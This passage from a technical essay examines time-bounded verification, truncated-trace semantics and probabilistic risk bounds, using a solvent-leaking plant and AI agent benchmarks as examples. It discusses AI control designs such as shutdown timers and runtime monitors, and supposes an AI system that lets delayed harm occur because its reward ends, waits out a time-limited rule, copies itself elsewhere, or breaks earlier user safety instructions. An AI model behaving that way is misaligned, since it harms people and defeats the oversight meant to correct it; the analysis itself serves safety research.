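Another solution is to limit the total time. *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification*, by Ouaknine and Worrell, surveys results on this approach, many of which they obtained with Alexander Rabinovich. Exact delays and any number of events are allowed, but everything has to happen before a fixed time N. The table compares three questions. Timed automata are finite machines with clocks, and first-order metric logic can refer to individual moments and to the moment one unit later.

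| Question | Unlimited time | Total time limited to N |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model satisfy an MTL formula? | undecidable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Does a model satisfy a formula of first-order metric logic? | undecidable | decidable, but non-elementary |
| Does one timed automaton accept everything that another accepts? | undecidable | 2EXPSPACE-complete |

"Non-elementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time or memory needed, and 2EXPSPACE allows the memory to grow doubly exponentially. Limiting the total time also makes MTL as expressive as first-order metric logic, which can express more than MTL when time is unlimited.

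Ouaknine and Worrell argue that verification over a bounded period suits many real systems. A run of a communication protocol normally has a time limit, and flight control software is reset between flights. They compare their approach to discounting the future, in which later errors matter less. They don't expect bounded verification to replace verification over unlimited time entirely. Their argument works when a system starts afresh at the end of each period, but restarting the plant's controller every five years would leave any leaked solvent in the ground.

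Undecidability also gives the town no reason to accept G[0,5] ¬c in place of G ¬c. MITL allows requirements over unlimited time, and the plant's rules contain no exact delays. The problem doesn't arise if the model has one state per year. Alur and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a digital clock records only whole ticks. A delay of "exactly 5" ticks can stand for anything from about 4.1 to 5.9 units of real time.

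Building a controller automatically is harder than checking one. Heim and Dimitrova note that in dense time the problem is undecidable for MTL, MITL, and even the safety fragment of MTL. It becomes decidable if one fixes in advance which clocks the controller has and which comparisons it can make with them.

### How to judge a record that stops

A simulation or a set of records often ends before it has settled every requirement. Somebody then has to decide how to count the open ones. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, distinguish three ways of reading a formula on a trace that has been cut off:

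- **Weak:** the formula holds if nothing has gone wrong so far.
- **Neutral:** the formula holds if it would be true were the record the complete trace.
- **Strong:** the formula holds if the record already contains everything needed to show that it is true.

Suppose the plant's records cover years 0 to 6. The tank leaked in year 1, nobody has pumped, the well is clean and the plant is still running.

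| Requirement | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬c | holds | holds | fails |
| F d | holds | fails | fails |
| (¬c) U d | holds | fails | fails |
| G (r → F k) | holds | fails | fails |
| F[0,3] k, counted from the leak | fails | fails | fails |
| G[0,5] ¬c | holds | holds | holds |

All three readings agree in the last two rows, because both windows closed before the records ended. In the other rows, the answer depends on the reading. Under the weak reading, F d holds on every finite record, so it would never count as failed, however long the plant ran. Under the strong reading, G ¬c fails on every finite record. Under the neutral reading, a prohibition holds if it has not been broken by the end of the record, and a promise fails if it has not been kept by then. If the records ended the day after a leak, G (r → F k) would therefore count as failed, although the crew still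 had three years to prevent the harm.

Eisner and colleagues define every atomic statement as holding weakly, but not strongly, on an empty record. Negation swaps the two readings, so ¬p holds weakly exactly when p does not hold strongly. As a result, "until" behaves like "weak until" under the weak reading, and "weak until" behaves like "until" under the strong one. On an infinite trace, the weak, neutral and strong readings coincide.

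They recommend the strong reading for a test designed to run until it has confirmed the correct output. The weak reading suits a monitor that runs alongside a test and does not affect its length. A formula fails weakly when the record contains an explanation of the violation in terms of the formula's parts. Weak failure therefore corresponds to the monitor's verdict "violated", except for the formulas that Kupferman and Vardi call pathological.

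The weak reading also describes what happens when a reset cancels a circuit's unfinished obligations. A contract could treat a sale of the plant the same way, so that the pumping rule lapses if the owners haven't broken it by then. Suppose the tank leaks in year 1, the deadline for pumping is year 4, the owners sell in year 3, and nobody ever pumps. The old owners have met the rule because they sold before the deadline. Unlike a reset, which clears the circuit's state, a sale leaves the solvent in the ground, so the town should insist that the obligation pass to the new owners.

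### Time limits in specifications for AI agents

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that checks how safely robots handle objects in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. They tested seven robot control models against temporal rules, such as that a robot must hold an object steadily until it releases it. On one of the two task suites, the share of runs that broke at least one rule rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest.

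Their rules use a version of temporal logic for finite traces that corresponds to the neutral reading. On a finite recording, an "eventually" without a deadline can fail only at the last frame, which leaves no time to observe whether the robot recovers. Huang and colleagues therefore replace it with

¬timeout U target,

where the timeout comes after 100 frames, or 5 seconds. Liquid that a robot pours must settle in a suitable container within 5 seconds, and a robot that hits an obstacle while opening a door must begin to retract within the same time.

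The prohibitions use weak until. Under one rule, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch anything clean until it has been sanitised. The simulator has no action for sanitising, so with an ordinary "until", every run in which the robot touched raw food would violate the rule. With weak until, the robot violates it only by touching something clean afterwards. Similarly, a robot that is still holding an object correctly when the recording stops does not violate a rule written with weak until.

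Eisner and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of rewriting. They argue that a user shouldn't have to replace "until" with "weak until" just because she is running a simulation. The five-second limit also causes a problem at the end of a recording. If the recording stops two seconds after a robot pours some water and the water hasn't settled, the formula is false under the neutral reading, although three seconds remained. The weak reading would solve both problems without any change to "until", but only if every promise had a deadline, because it accepts every unfulfilled promise that has none.

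Huang and colleagues also weaken a prohibition by counting a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, or one second. To test this threshold, they compared the monitor's verdicts with 100 cases that a human reviewer had confirmed. Agreement was complete for thresholds up to 20 frames but fell to 75% at 40 frames. The comparison supports one second as a definition of sustained contact in these recordings, but it doesn't show that shorter contacts are harmless.

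Other sets of requirements have no numerical deadlines. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks household agents against rules such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off". It leaves out rules with time limits because current simulators don't model the passage of time accurately enough. As written, the stove rule allows an agent to turn off the stove after it has caused a fire. But the checks cover finite runs, so the end of the simulation is in effect the deadline.

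Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 requirements for systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. A typical one is

AG (request → AF response),

where A means "on every possible path". Every request must eventually receive a response, but none of the formulas sets a number of seconds or days. Timeouts appear only as events that can move a task from one stage to another. This is enough to rule out a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever. Allegrini and colleagues also say that one of these requirements, that the system eventually clarifies what each user wants, prevents denial of service through endless ambiguity. A system that took a month over each clarification would meet it, yet would be useless to most users.

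The explicit deadlines in these three sets all apply to promises and are a few seconds long. The prohibitions have no stated end, but a test can check them only until the recording stops. A robot that passes the forbidden-contact test has therefore satisfied the prohibition for the length of one run, even though the formula has no time limit.

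## What is lost when the limit is shorter than the delay?

If a time limit ends before the harm can appear, the requirement gives no protection against that harm. At the plant, solvent takes at least 8 years to reach the well, so a promise of clean water for 5 years after a leak is kept even if nobody ever pumps. Repeating the check every five years doesn't solve the problem, because it may be too late to pump by the time a check fails. A short check can be enough, however, if it covers both whether the water is clean and whether somebody could still save the well.

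### Nothing after the window counts

Whether a trace satisfies G[0,5] ¬c depends only on its first six states, from year 0 to year 5. If σ satisfies the formula, then for every infinite sequence of states β,

σ[..6]β ⊨ G[0,5] ¬c.

In β, the well may be contaminated in year 6 and in every later year.

Adding more rules of the same kind doesn't help, because a hundred rules that all end by year 30 don't constrain year 31.

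A trace satisfies the unlimited claim G ¬c exactly when it satisfies G[0,T] ¬c for every T, since any contamination happens in some year and violates every window that includes that year. But no single T is enough, because for each T some trace stays clean through year T and is contaminated in year T + 1.

### How much contamination a window catches

Suppose the solvent from an unpumped leak is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 8 and 12 years after the leak. For T between 8 and 12, a window of T years that starts at the leak catches (T − 8)/4 of all contaminations. A 5-year window catches none, a 10-year window catches half, and a 12-year window catches all of them. Extending the window from 5 years to 8 catches no more contaminations, but each further year up to 12 catches another quarter of them.

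A calendar window does much worse, because a leak near its end has little time to show up. Suppose there is one leak, equally likely at any moment in the window, and nobody pumps. The average delay is 10 years, so if T is at least 12, a calendar window of T years catches (T − 10)/T of the contaminations.

| Length of the window | Share caught if it starts at the leak | Share caught if it starts when the plant opens |
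|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 50% | 5% |
| 12 years | 100% | 17% |
| 20 years | 100% | 50% |
| 40 years | 100% | 75% |
| 100 years | 100% | 90% |

The last column counts only leaks that happen within the window. A window of twice the average delay still misses half of the contaminations and every leak in the final 8 years. The loss may be larger than these averages if the owners select AI systems for clean records, because that favours systems whose harm arrives after the window closes.

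These shares apply to what happens after one real leak. A verifier checks every trace that the model allows, so a single early arrival is enough to reject a controller. If every unpumped leak could reach the well after exactly 8 years, a window of 8 years after each leak is long enough, because any controller that leaves a leak in the ground has some trace on which contamination arrives within the window and violates the rule. A proof on this model therefore needs a window at least as long as the shortest possible delay, but a clean record shows that a past leak was harmless only if the window covers the longest possible delay.

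If the limit is shorter than the shortest delay, the town learns nothing about the controller from a proof, even a valid one. If the ground is clean when the plant opens, G[0,5] ¬c holds for every controller in the model, including one that drains the whole tank into the ground in year 1.

### Checking again every five years

Consecutive five-year windows starting at year 0 together cover all future time. If the plant passed every check, and each check started from the true state of the ground, the well would stay clean forever. The difficulty is what the owners can do when a check fails.

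Suppose the tank leaks in year 1 and the controller never pumps. Before the plant opens, the verifier checks years 0 to 5, and the check passes because no leak can contaminate the well that soon. In year 5 the verifier checks years 5 to 10, starting from a state with a four-year-old leak in the ground. This check fails because contamination may come in year 9, but pumping had to happen by year 4 to prevent this. The owners can shut the plant to prevent new leaks, but the solvent already in the ground will still reach the well.

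Both checks were correct, but they were too far apart and their windows were too short. An extra check in year 4 with the same five-year window would have covered year 9 and failed while pumping could still save the well. With a four-year window, annual checks would pass in year 4 and fail in year 5, one year too late to save the well.

More generally, suppose the checks come every p years, where p is at most 4. At the last check before the pumping deadline, a leak may be only 4 − p years old. The earliest contamination is then 8 − (4 − p) years away, so the window must be at least p + 4 years long. If the checks are five years apart, a leak can happen and pass its deadline between two of them. The verifier would then have to catch the problem before the plant opens, using a window of at least 9 years. That window includes the contamination that a leak in year 1 could cause, so the controller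 that never pumps would fail at once.

Each check also depends on what the verifier assumes about the ground at the start. If nobody has noticed the leak, the verifier in year 5 may assume the ground is clean, and the check for years 5 to 10 passes. The solvent may then contaminate the town's well in year 10, even though both checks passed. A sound check would start from every state that fits the observations. Without a borehole beside the tank, those include states in which solvent has already leaked, so the check would fail even at a plant that had never leaked.

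### Deployment for a fixed period

Dalrymple and colleagues propose limited deployment to make guarantees more reliable. The AI system runs for a finite period, and if nobody has successfully verified it again by the end, "operations shut down or transition to a safe mode". With a shorter period, the world model has to be accurate for less time, and the pump is more likely to behave as modelled for 5 years than for 50. They also recognise that a shutdown may be unsafe unless a backup system can take over.

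At the plant, the backup would need a pump and would have to start by year 4. If it takes over at the end of a five-year deployment, it will be too late to save the well. The guarantee for the first five years therefore has to cover the state of the ground when the AI system's deployment ends, as well as the state of the water.

Much shorter periods are possible. In forum comments on a related design, the Open Agency Architecture, davidad (David Dalrymple) describes top-level AI agents that run for days, after which human operators decide whether to redeploy them. These agents hand narrower tasks to other agents with even shorter time limits, and decide automatically whether to renew them. If the operators made one decision a day, they would have about 1,100 chances to order pumping in the three years when it helps. But they would miss every one if each review covered only the state of the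 well over the next few days.

The design also puts a time limit on what the AI system is trained to achieve. If a system has what davidad calls a shutdown timer, its reward does not depend on what happens after the timer expires. Suppose the AI system at the plant earns up to 1 point a year for production, and loses 10 points if it is still running after year 5. It can earn at most 5 points by then, so it always scores higher by shutting down on time. It also has no reason to persuade people to extend its time, unless training has given it goals other than the reward.

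However, like a penalty for running time, the timer removes the reason to pump. Suppose pumping lowers the score by half a point through lost production, and each contaminated year lowers it by 100 points. After a leak in year 1, contamination comes in year 9 at the earliest, too late to affect the reward, so the highest-scoring policy is to leave the solvent in the ground. With a 20-year timer, the reward would give the system a reason to pump only if the leak happened in year 12 or earlier.

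### A fail-safe against lock-in

Some people see the expiry of an AI system's goals as an advantage. In a forum discussion of guaranteed safe AI, one participant proposed time-bounded utility functions, which assign value only to what happens within a fixed period, as a fail-safe against lock-in. The participant worried that a cautious AI system might keep the world on a single least-harmful path because its specification ruled out every other. At the plant, a system that had to protect the aquifer forever might block every new building and borehole in the town. If its goals covered only five years, the town could change course after they expired.

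Another participant asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about outcomes beyond the time limit. At the plant it would, if contamination counted only in the AI system's reward. But the reward and the specification can have different limits. The reward could end in year 5 while a verifier separately checked that the system pumps out every leak within three years. In davidad's design, a proposed controller likewise has to come with an argument that it satisfies a formal specification. Limiting the reward then doesn't remove the guarantee, provided that the specification covers delayed harm.

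The time limit is also an incomplete fail-safe against lock-in, because it ends only those restrictions that the system has to keep enforcing. If the AI system fills the town's boreholes with concrete in year 3, they will still be blocked when its goals expire in year 5.

A commenter on the Open Agency Architecture raised a more general dilemma by asking whether catastrophe had to be absent forever or only for a while. Requiring this forever means classifying futures that nobody today knows how to judge. In the commenter's example, self-replicating machines take the world apart, record in detail how it was, and use the recordings in some complicated calculation. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the calculation. If the requirement covers only a limited time, a hostile AI system can wait until that time is over.

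For the plant, only the second half of the dilemma is a problem, because everyone agrees that solvent in the drinking water is bad whenever it occurs. For civilisation as a whole, both halves are serious. If the requirement has a time limit, the people who write it don't have to judge the distant future, but they still have to decide which conditions at the end of the period would leave that future open.

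### Checking that recovery is still possible

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, doubts that long guarantees are feasible and expects at best guarantees "over short periods of time". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which quotes this objection, accepts that how far ahead anybody can verify a policy is an open question, but argues that short guarantees could still be very useful. A shorter period makes each policy easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one.

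The main reply relies on black-box simplex, a design that combines an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative baseline controller. The verifier only has to show, over at least two time steps, that the system stays in a state from which the baseline controller could recover, not that the advanced controller always keeps the system safe. If two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system out of the recoverable states, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

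In the plant example, the AI system is the advanced controller, and the baseline controller is a small program that starts the pump whenever there is an unpumped leak. A state is recoverable if the well is clean and no unpumped leak is older than 3 years. The table follows the leak from year 1, assuming nobody pumps, and compares this recoverability check with the five-year check of the water.

| Year | Age of the leak | Will the well certainly stay clean for 5 more years? | Will the well still be recoverable in 2 years without pumping? |
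|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 4 | no | no |

The recoverability check fails in year 3. The baseline controller takes over and pumps in year 4, and the well stays clean. Although this check looks only two years ahead, it gives an earlier warning than the five-year check. So the reply succeeds on this example, where a two-year horizon is enough even though the harm would take 8 to 12 years to appear.

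The design works because somebody has already proved that the baseline controller keeps the well clean forever if it starts from any recoverable state. Defining those states required this proof, which relies on the whole world model, including how the solvent moves underground. But the proof concerns a simple program, and nobody has to repeat it when the advanced controller changes. The design therefore answers Dickson's objection only where it is feasible to prove a long-term guarantee for some simpler controller.

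The design also needs timely detection. The baseline controller starts one step after a failed check, so the check must fail by the time the leak is 2 years old. Checking the borehole beside the tank detects the leak soon enough, but sampling the well does not.

The baseline controller must also be able to undo the early stages of the harm. If the county owns the pump, the baseline controller can only close valves, so no state with a leak is recoverable. The method can still prevent overfilling by handing over control before the tank is too full, but it can't help against corrosion. If an advanced AI system has copied itself to computers elsewhere, replacing its controller at the plant doesn't affect the copies.

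*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents the approach as best suited to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This restriction matters for delayed harm because engineers can say which states of a power grid are recoverable, but nobody knows at what point a society that is gradually handing decisions to AI systems could no longer take them back.

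### An early condition in place of a long simulation

A second exchange with Dickson concerns biological harm, which can take years to develop. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only a precise forecast would require this. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus enter. Each interaction takes place in a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres.

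If the virus can't enter any cell, no infection starts. A test can therefore check for entry instead of simulating the years that follow, just as the town can forbid leaks instead of tracking solvent for 12 years. The rule is again stricter, since the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm. Somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a person's cells, which a test for viral entry would not detect.

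### Limits that lose nothing

Shortening a requirement is harmless if the model has a proven maximum delay and the window is at least that long. Suppose every contamination occurs within 12 years after some leak. Then G (r → G[0,12] ¬c) is equivalent to G ¬c on the model. If contamination occurs in year i, a leak occurred in some year j with i − j ≤ 12, so the contamination falls in the window for that leak and violates the rule.

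A calendar window also has to extend past the last possible leak. If the owners must permanently empty the tank by year 40, the window has to run to year 52. If the plant may operate forever, no calendar window is long enough.

The maximum delay has to come from a proof or from physical reasoning, because records tend to understate it. If the oldest comparable plant opened 20 years ago, nobody can have observed a delay of more than 20 years. If the solvent takes 60 years to cause harm in some kinds of rock, those leaks appear in the records as harmless, and a window based on the longest recorded delay would miss all of them.

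Without a known maximum, the town can add a condition on the state at the end of the window. Control engineers call this a terminal constraint. For five-year periods, let E be the condition "the well is clean and no unpumped leak is older than 2 years", counted before any pumping that year. The verifier has to show that:

1. E holds when the plant opens.
2. If E holds at the start of a period, the well stays clean throughout the period and E holds again at its end.

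By induction, the well then stays clean in every period. This is the invariant rule with five-year steps instead of one-year steps. It is slightly more flexible because E needs to hold only on the renewal dates, so a leak may reach age 3 in the middle of a period as long as somebody then pumps it out.

The right condition depends on what follows the period. Under E, a two-year-old leak may be in the ground at the end of year 5, and somebody has to pump by the end of year 6. That is acceptable if another verified controller or a backup pump takes over at once. Otherwise the period has to end with no solvent in the ground, as with a system that halts for good, which may require the AI system to stop production early.

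### How deep a search has to go

A search over a fixed number of steps can sometimes prove a claim about unlimited time. In bounded model checking, which Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced in 1999, a program looks for a violation within a given number of steps from the initial states. A completeness threshold is a number of steps large enough that, if no violation occurs within it, none exists.

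For a claim such as G ¬c, it is enough to search as deep as the most remote reachable state, which is the one whose shortest path from the start is longest. For example, a model of the plant without a pump starts with no leak, and a leak may occur in any later year. Its state records either the age of the oldest leak or that the well is contaminated. The model can reach age 0 in year 1, age 1 in year 2, and so on up to age 11 in year 12. It can reach contamination from year 9 on. A search of 12 steps therefore finds every reachable state.

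A search of 5 steps ends before the threshold and finds no contamination, while a search of 9 steps finds a violation. With the controller that pumps at age 2, the search finds all four reachable states within 3 steps, so 3 steps are enough to prove that the well stays clean forever, even though the onset delay is at least 8 years.

The threshold depends on everything in the model that can change. Suppose the tank can't leak until it is 30 years old. A model without a pump then takes 41 steps to reach its farthest state, an eleven-year-old leak. An engineer who kept the old threshold of 12 would find no leak and wrongly conclude that the plant was safe.

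Finding the smallest threshold can be as hard as verifying the claim by other means, so engineers often use a larger number that is easier to compute. One choice is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, because the shortest path to any state never repeats one. This length can be far larger than necessary. If the plant has 1,000 production levels and can switch between any two in a year, every level is at most one step away, but a path that never repeats a level can visit all 1,000.

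A completeness threshold applies to a search that covers all traces of a model, so the town can't use it to work out how long to watch the real plant.

### A fixed limit that nobody has named

Experts may be sure that a delay has a fixed limit without knowing what the limit is. In 2007, Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi introduced a logic for this situation, Prompt-LTL, which adds an operator Fₚ, "promptly eventually", to ordinary temporal logic. A system satisfies G (r → Fₚ k) if, for some number n, somebody pumps within n years of each leak. The number can be anything, but it has to be the same for all leaks and all traces of the system.

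This is stronger than G (r → F k). If the crew pumps out the first leak after 1 year, the second after 2 years, the third after 3 and so on forever, it keeps the ordinary promise but not the prompt one. The prompt promise is still weaker than a promise with any stated deadline, and no observation can refute it, because even after a delay of 200 years the limit might be 300.

If F d holds in a finite model, some fixed limit on the wait exists, as Schuppan's step count showed. Other liveness properties can hold in a finite model without such a limit. Suppose a tank leaks at most once, and the contamination later clears up for good. Every trace then satisfies FG ¬c, "contamination eventually stops for good". But the leak can come in any year, however late, so there is no latest date for the final clean period to start, and the model does not satisfy Fₚ G ¬c.

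Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi check prompt promises by a method close to the standard ones for temporal logic. They colour the years in alternating blocks of red and blue, and require the crew to pump out each leak before the colour changes twice. An ordinary temporal formula can express this requirement without a number. If the crew always pumps within 3 years, colouring the years in blocks of 3 satisfies the formula, because the colour changes at most once between a leak and its pumping. Conversely, if the formula holds and no block is longer than n years, the crew pumps within 2n years of every leak.

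The town needs to know how long the limit is, because a limit of 40 years would satisfy the prompt rule and still ruin the well. In a finite model, the verifier can find the smallest limit by trying 0 years, then 1, then 2, and the search will end if the prompt rule holds. The town can then compare that limit with the 3 years in which pumping helps.

The same applies to the onset delay. Suppose hydrologists can show that the solvent always arrives within some fixed time, but not how long that time is. Some window is then long enough to catch every contamination, but the town can't safely pick a number such as 12 or 50 years. It does better to require that no old leak is in the ground at the end of each period, because this protects the well whether the solvent would have taken 8 years or 500.

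## Can a bound on probability replace the word "never"?

Over a fixed period, a small enough probability of catastrophe can be nearly as good as "never". Over unlimited time, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low. If the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, there is a good chance that no catastrophe ever happens.

### How small risks add up

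A proof that the well stays clean assumes that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for n steps on the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.0001 a day, the guarantee over ten years is 0.69. With delayed harm, n has to include the delay. If the plant runs for ten years and the last leak may take another 12 years to reach the well, the model has to be right for 22 years, and the guarantee falls to 0.45.

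This bound is cautious in one respect, since an error in the model need not cause harm. But it assumes that the risk of an error on each day is at most ε given that the model has been right so far. If ε only limits each day's risk taken separately, the guarantee is 1 − nε, or 0.635 for the ten years.

The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes themselves. The table gives the chance that none happens, for three constant levels of yearly risk.

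| Risk per year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Lowering the risk extends the period for which the guarantee is useful, but every row eventually falls to zero. To see why, let hᵢ be the probability of a catastrophe in year i, given that none has happened before. The chance of n years without one is

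(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If every hᵢ is at least some fixed number h above 0, the product is at most (1 − h)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the probability that no catastrophe ever happens is 0.

The chance of escaping forever can still be 0 if the risk shrinks over time. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the product (1 − h₁)…(1 − hₙ) is at most e raised to the power −(h₁ + … + hₙ), which approaches 0 if the sum of the risks grows without limit. If the sum is finite, it is an upper limit on the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. For example, if the risk is 0.005 in year 1 and halves each year after that, the risks add up to 0.01, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is just under 1%.

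Some risks shrink too slowly for their sum to stay bounded. If the risk in year i is 0.01/i, the sum has no limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain, but it takes nearly 10³⁰ years for the chance of one to reach 50%. "Certain in the end" can describe a danger that no one has reason to worry about, so a useful claim about risk has to include a timescale.

The first-year risk isn't enough to determine whether a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Suppose one plant has a 0.1% risk of disaster every year. A second plant has a 10% chance of standing on faulty foundations, which would give it a 1% risk every year, and no risk otherwise. Both have a 0.1% risk in the first year. The first plant will certainly have a disaster if it runs forever, but the second has a 90% chance of never having one. After 100 years without a disaster, the second plant's risk has fallen to about 0.04% a year,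 because its foundations are now more likely to be sound.

### Risk in long-running AI agents

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to long-running AI agents that break a safety instruction the user gave much earlier in the conversation, with no attacker involved. The paper calls each moment at which the agent could break the instruction a "safety-critical opportunity". Suppose that, if the agent has not yet broken the instruction, its probability of doing so at the k-th opportunity is at least εₖ. If the εₖ sum to infinity, the agent will eventually break the instruction with probability 1, even if the opportunities are not independent.

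To measure how often such failures happen, Shen and colleagues built 103 test scenarios in areas such as email, finance and file management. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages on subjects such as Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The user repeats the backup instruction in one version and omits it in another. Each scenario also has two versions with a short history, which makes 412 test cases. They ran every case five times on each of seven models.

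A matched pair counted as a failure only if the agent completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it, both times after a long history. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of matched pairs. The other models' failure rates ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Without a reminder, GPT-5.5 completed 1.0% of tasks unsafely after a short history and 12.4% after a long one.

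If each such task carried a 12.4% risk regardless of what happened before, the probability of at least one violation in 20 tasks would be 93%. But the experiment doesn't show that the risk behaves this way. Each run tests a single resumed task, and the failures may be concentrated in a few scenarios that a given user never meets, like the faulty foundations of the second plant. Shen and colleagues point out that a positive risk at every step is not enough for their theorem, and that the risk can fall to zero once an agent enters a region verified to be safe.

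Their remedy, STAR-Guard, has two layers. The first stores safety instructions and adds the relevant ones to the agent's context when a task resumes. The second, like the monitor on the plant's inlet valve, checks each proposed action before it takes effect. It repairs or blocks any action that breaks a stored rule. With both layers, GPT-5.5's unsafe completions fell from 12.4% to zero, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Qwen3.5-4B's unsafe completions fell from 31.1% to 1.9%.

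Zero failures in 515 runs is a good result, but it can't rule out a small risk. An agent with a 0.5% risk of a violation per task would get through 515 independent runs without one about 8% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the same agent would have a 99% chance of at least one violation. The stronger argument for the second layer is the logical one that a forbidden action can't reach the outside world if the layer has stored the right rule and recognises when it applies. The remaining risk comes from the language model that extracts and matches the rules.

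### Proving a bound on the risk

To prove that the chance of harm stays low forever, one can look for a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, set out the method for systems that move at random from state to state. One needs a function B that assigns a number to each state, such that:

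1. B is never negative.
2. B is at most γ in every initial state.
3. B is at least 1 in every harmful state.
4. In every state, the expected value of B at the next step is at most its present value.

The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most γ. If we freeze the value of B as soon as harm occurs, its expected value after T steps is still at most γ, by condition 4. The traces with harm within T steps contribute at least their total probability to this expected value, and the others contribute at least 0. So the probability of harm within T steps is at most γ. Since this bound holds for every T, it also holds for unlimited time. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ville's inequality.

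Suppose the owners have closed the plant but left 3 barrels of solvent in the ground. Each year, pumping removes one barrel with probability 2/3, and with probability 1/3 another barrel seeps out of the old pipes instead. Once the ground is clean it stays clean, but if 10 barrels ever collect, the solvent is certain to reach the well. For x barrels, let B = 2ˣ/2¹⁰. The expected value next year is

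(⅔ · 2ˣ⁻¹ + ⅓ · 2ˣ⁺¹) / 2¹⁰ = 2ˣ/2¹⁰,

so B doesn't rise on average. It starts at 8/1024, which proves that the chance of ever contaminating the well is at most 0.8%. The exact figure is 0.7%. As with the invariant for the pumping controller, the onset delay plays no part in the proof.

Now suppose the plant is still running, so that even clean ground has a 1/3 chance of receiving a new barrel each year. When x is 0, the expected value of B rises by 1/3072, so condition 4 fails. Jagtap and colleagues use a weaker condition that allows the expected value to rise by up to a constant c at each step. A function that meets it is called a c-martingale. The chance of harm within T steps is then at most

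γ + cT.

For the running plant, this gives 4% over 100 years and 33% over 1,000 years. After about 3,050 years the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A better choice of B could improve these figures, but it couldn't give a useful bound for unlimited time, because ten bad years in a row are enough to contaminate the well from any starting point, and every decade has the same small chance of being that bad.

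This limitation is general. Jagtap and colleagues note that the stronger condition requires a system that settles down and whose randomness vanishes once it has settled, as at the closed plant. Cao and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a system must stay within a bounded region while random shocks with a bell-curve distribution push it. Since a shock can be any size, the system will almost surely leave the region eventually, and the only provable bound on its chance of staying there forever is zero.

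Much of the research therefore deals with fixed periods. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that most existing work on verifying the safety of random systems builds on c-martingales, which allow a limited rise in expected value. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) lets the permitted rise depend on the state, which gave tighter bounds in its experiments. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for some systems that change continuously, a polynomial certificate exists if the system is safe over the period with some margin.

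The probabilities in the model may be uncertain. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends certificates to models with unknown parameters, so that one proof covers a range of values. Suppose we know only that the chance of removing a barrel from the closed plant in a given year is at least 60%. The function 1.5ˣ/1.5¹⁰ works for every value in that range, but the bound rises from 0.8% to 5.9%, so a modest error in estimating how well the pump works can matter more than the length of the guarantee.

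Mallik and Žikelić write that their safety certificates do not work for a probability of exactly 1, because the conditions then require dividing by zero. In that case, they suggest using a non-probabilistic certificate, such as an invariant, to prove that harm is impossible. Earlier certificates could only prove that a requirement like "every contamination eventually ends" holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extend the method to other probabilities.

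### Safety and liveness for probabilities

"The chance of contamination is at most 1%" is not a property in the 1985 sense, because no single trace has a probability of contamination. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) therefore replaces traces with trees. A tree contains every possible course of events, with a probability on each branch, and a prefix is the part of the tree down to some finite depth. As with traces, a requirement is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a prefix whose continuations all violate it too. It is a liveness property if every prefix has a continuation that satisfies it.

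Write P(F c) for the probability that the well is ever contaminated.

| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination has a chance of at most 1% | P(F c) ≤ 0.01 | safety |
| Contamination has a chance below 1% | P(F c) < 0.01 | neither |
| The well has some chance of staying clean forever | P(G ¬c) > 0 | neither |
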